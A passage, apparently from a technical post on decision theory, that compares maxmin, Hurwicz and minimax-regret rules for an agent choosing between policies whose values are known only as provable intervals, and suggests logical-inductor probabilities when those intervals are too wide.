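| Hurwicz, with α = 1/2 | Accepts | Accepts either | Keeps the policy |

If C and D never halt, E(U) is 0.35 and only the maxmin agent chooses correctly. If C halts with utility 0.8, E(U) is at least 0.45 and only the maxmin agent chooses wrongly. The interval alone doesn't show which of these cases is more likely.

None of these rules helps with the very wide intervals that the 2014 proposal produces after a long and noisy history. If the agent can prove only that two policies are each worth between 0 and 1, both have a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1. If the two values can vary independently, both have a maximum regret of 1. To prefer one policy, the agent has to use evidence weaker than proof, such as the probability that a logical inductor would assign to the claim that one policy is better.
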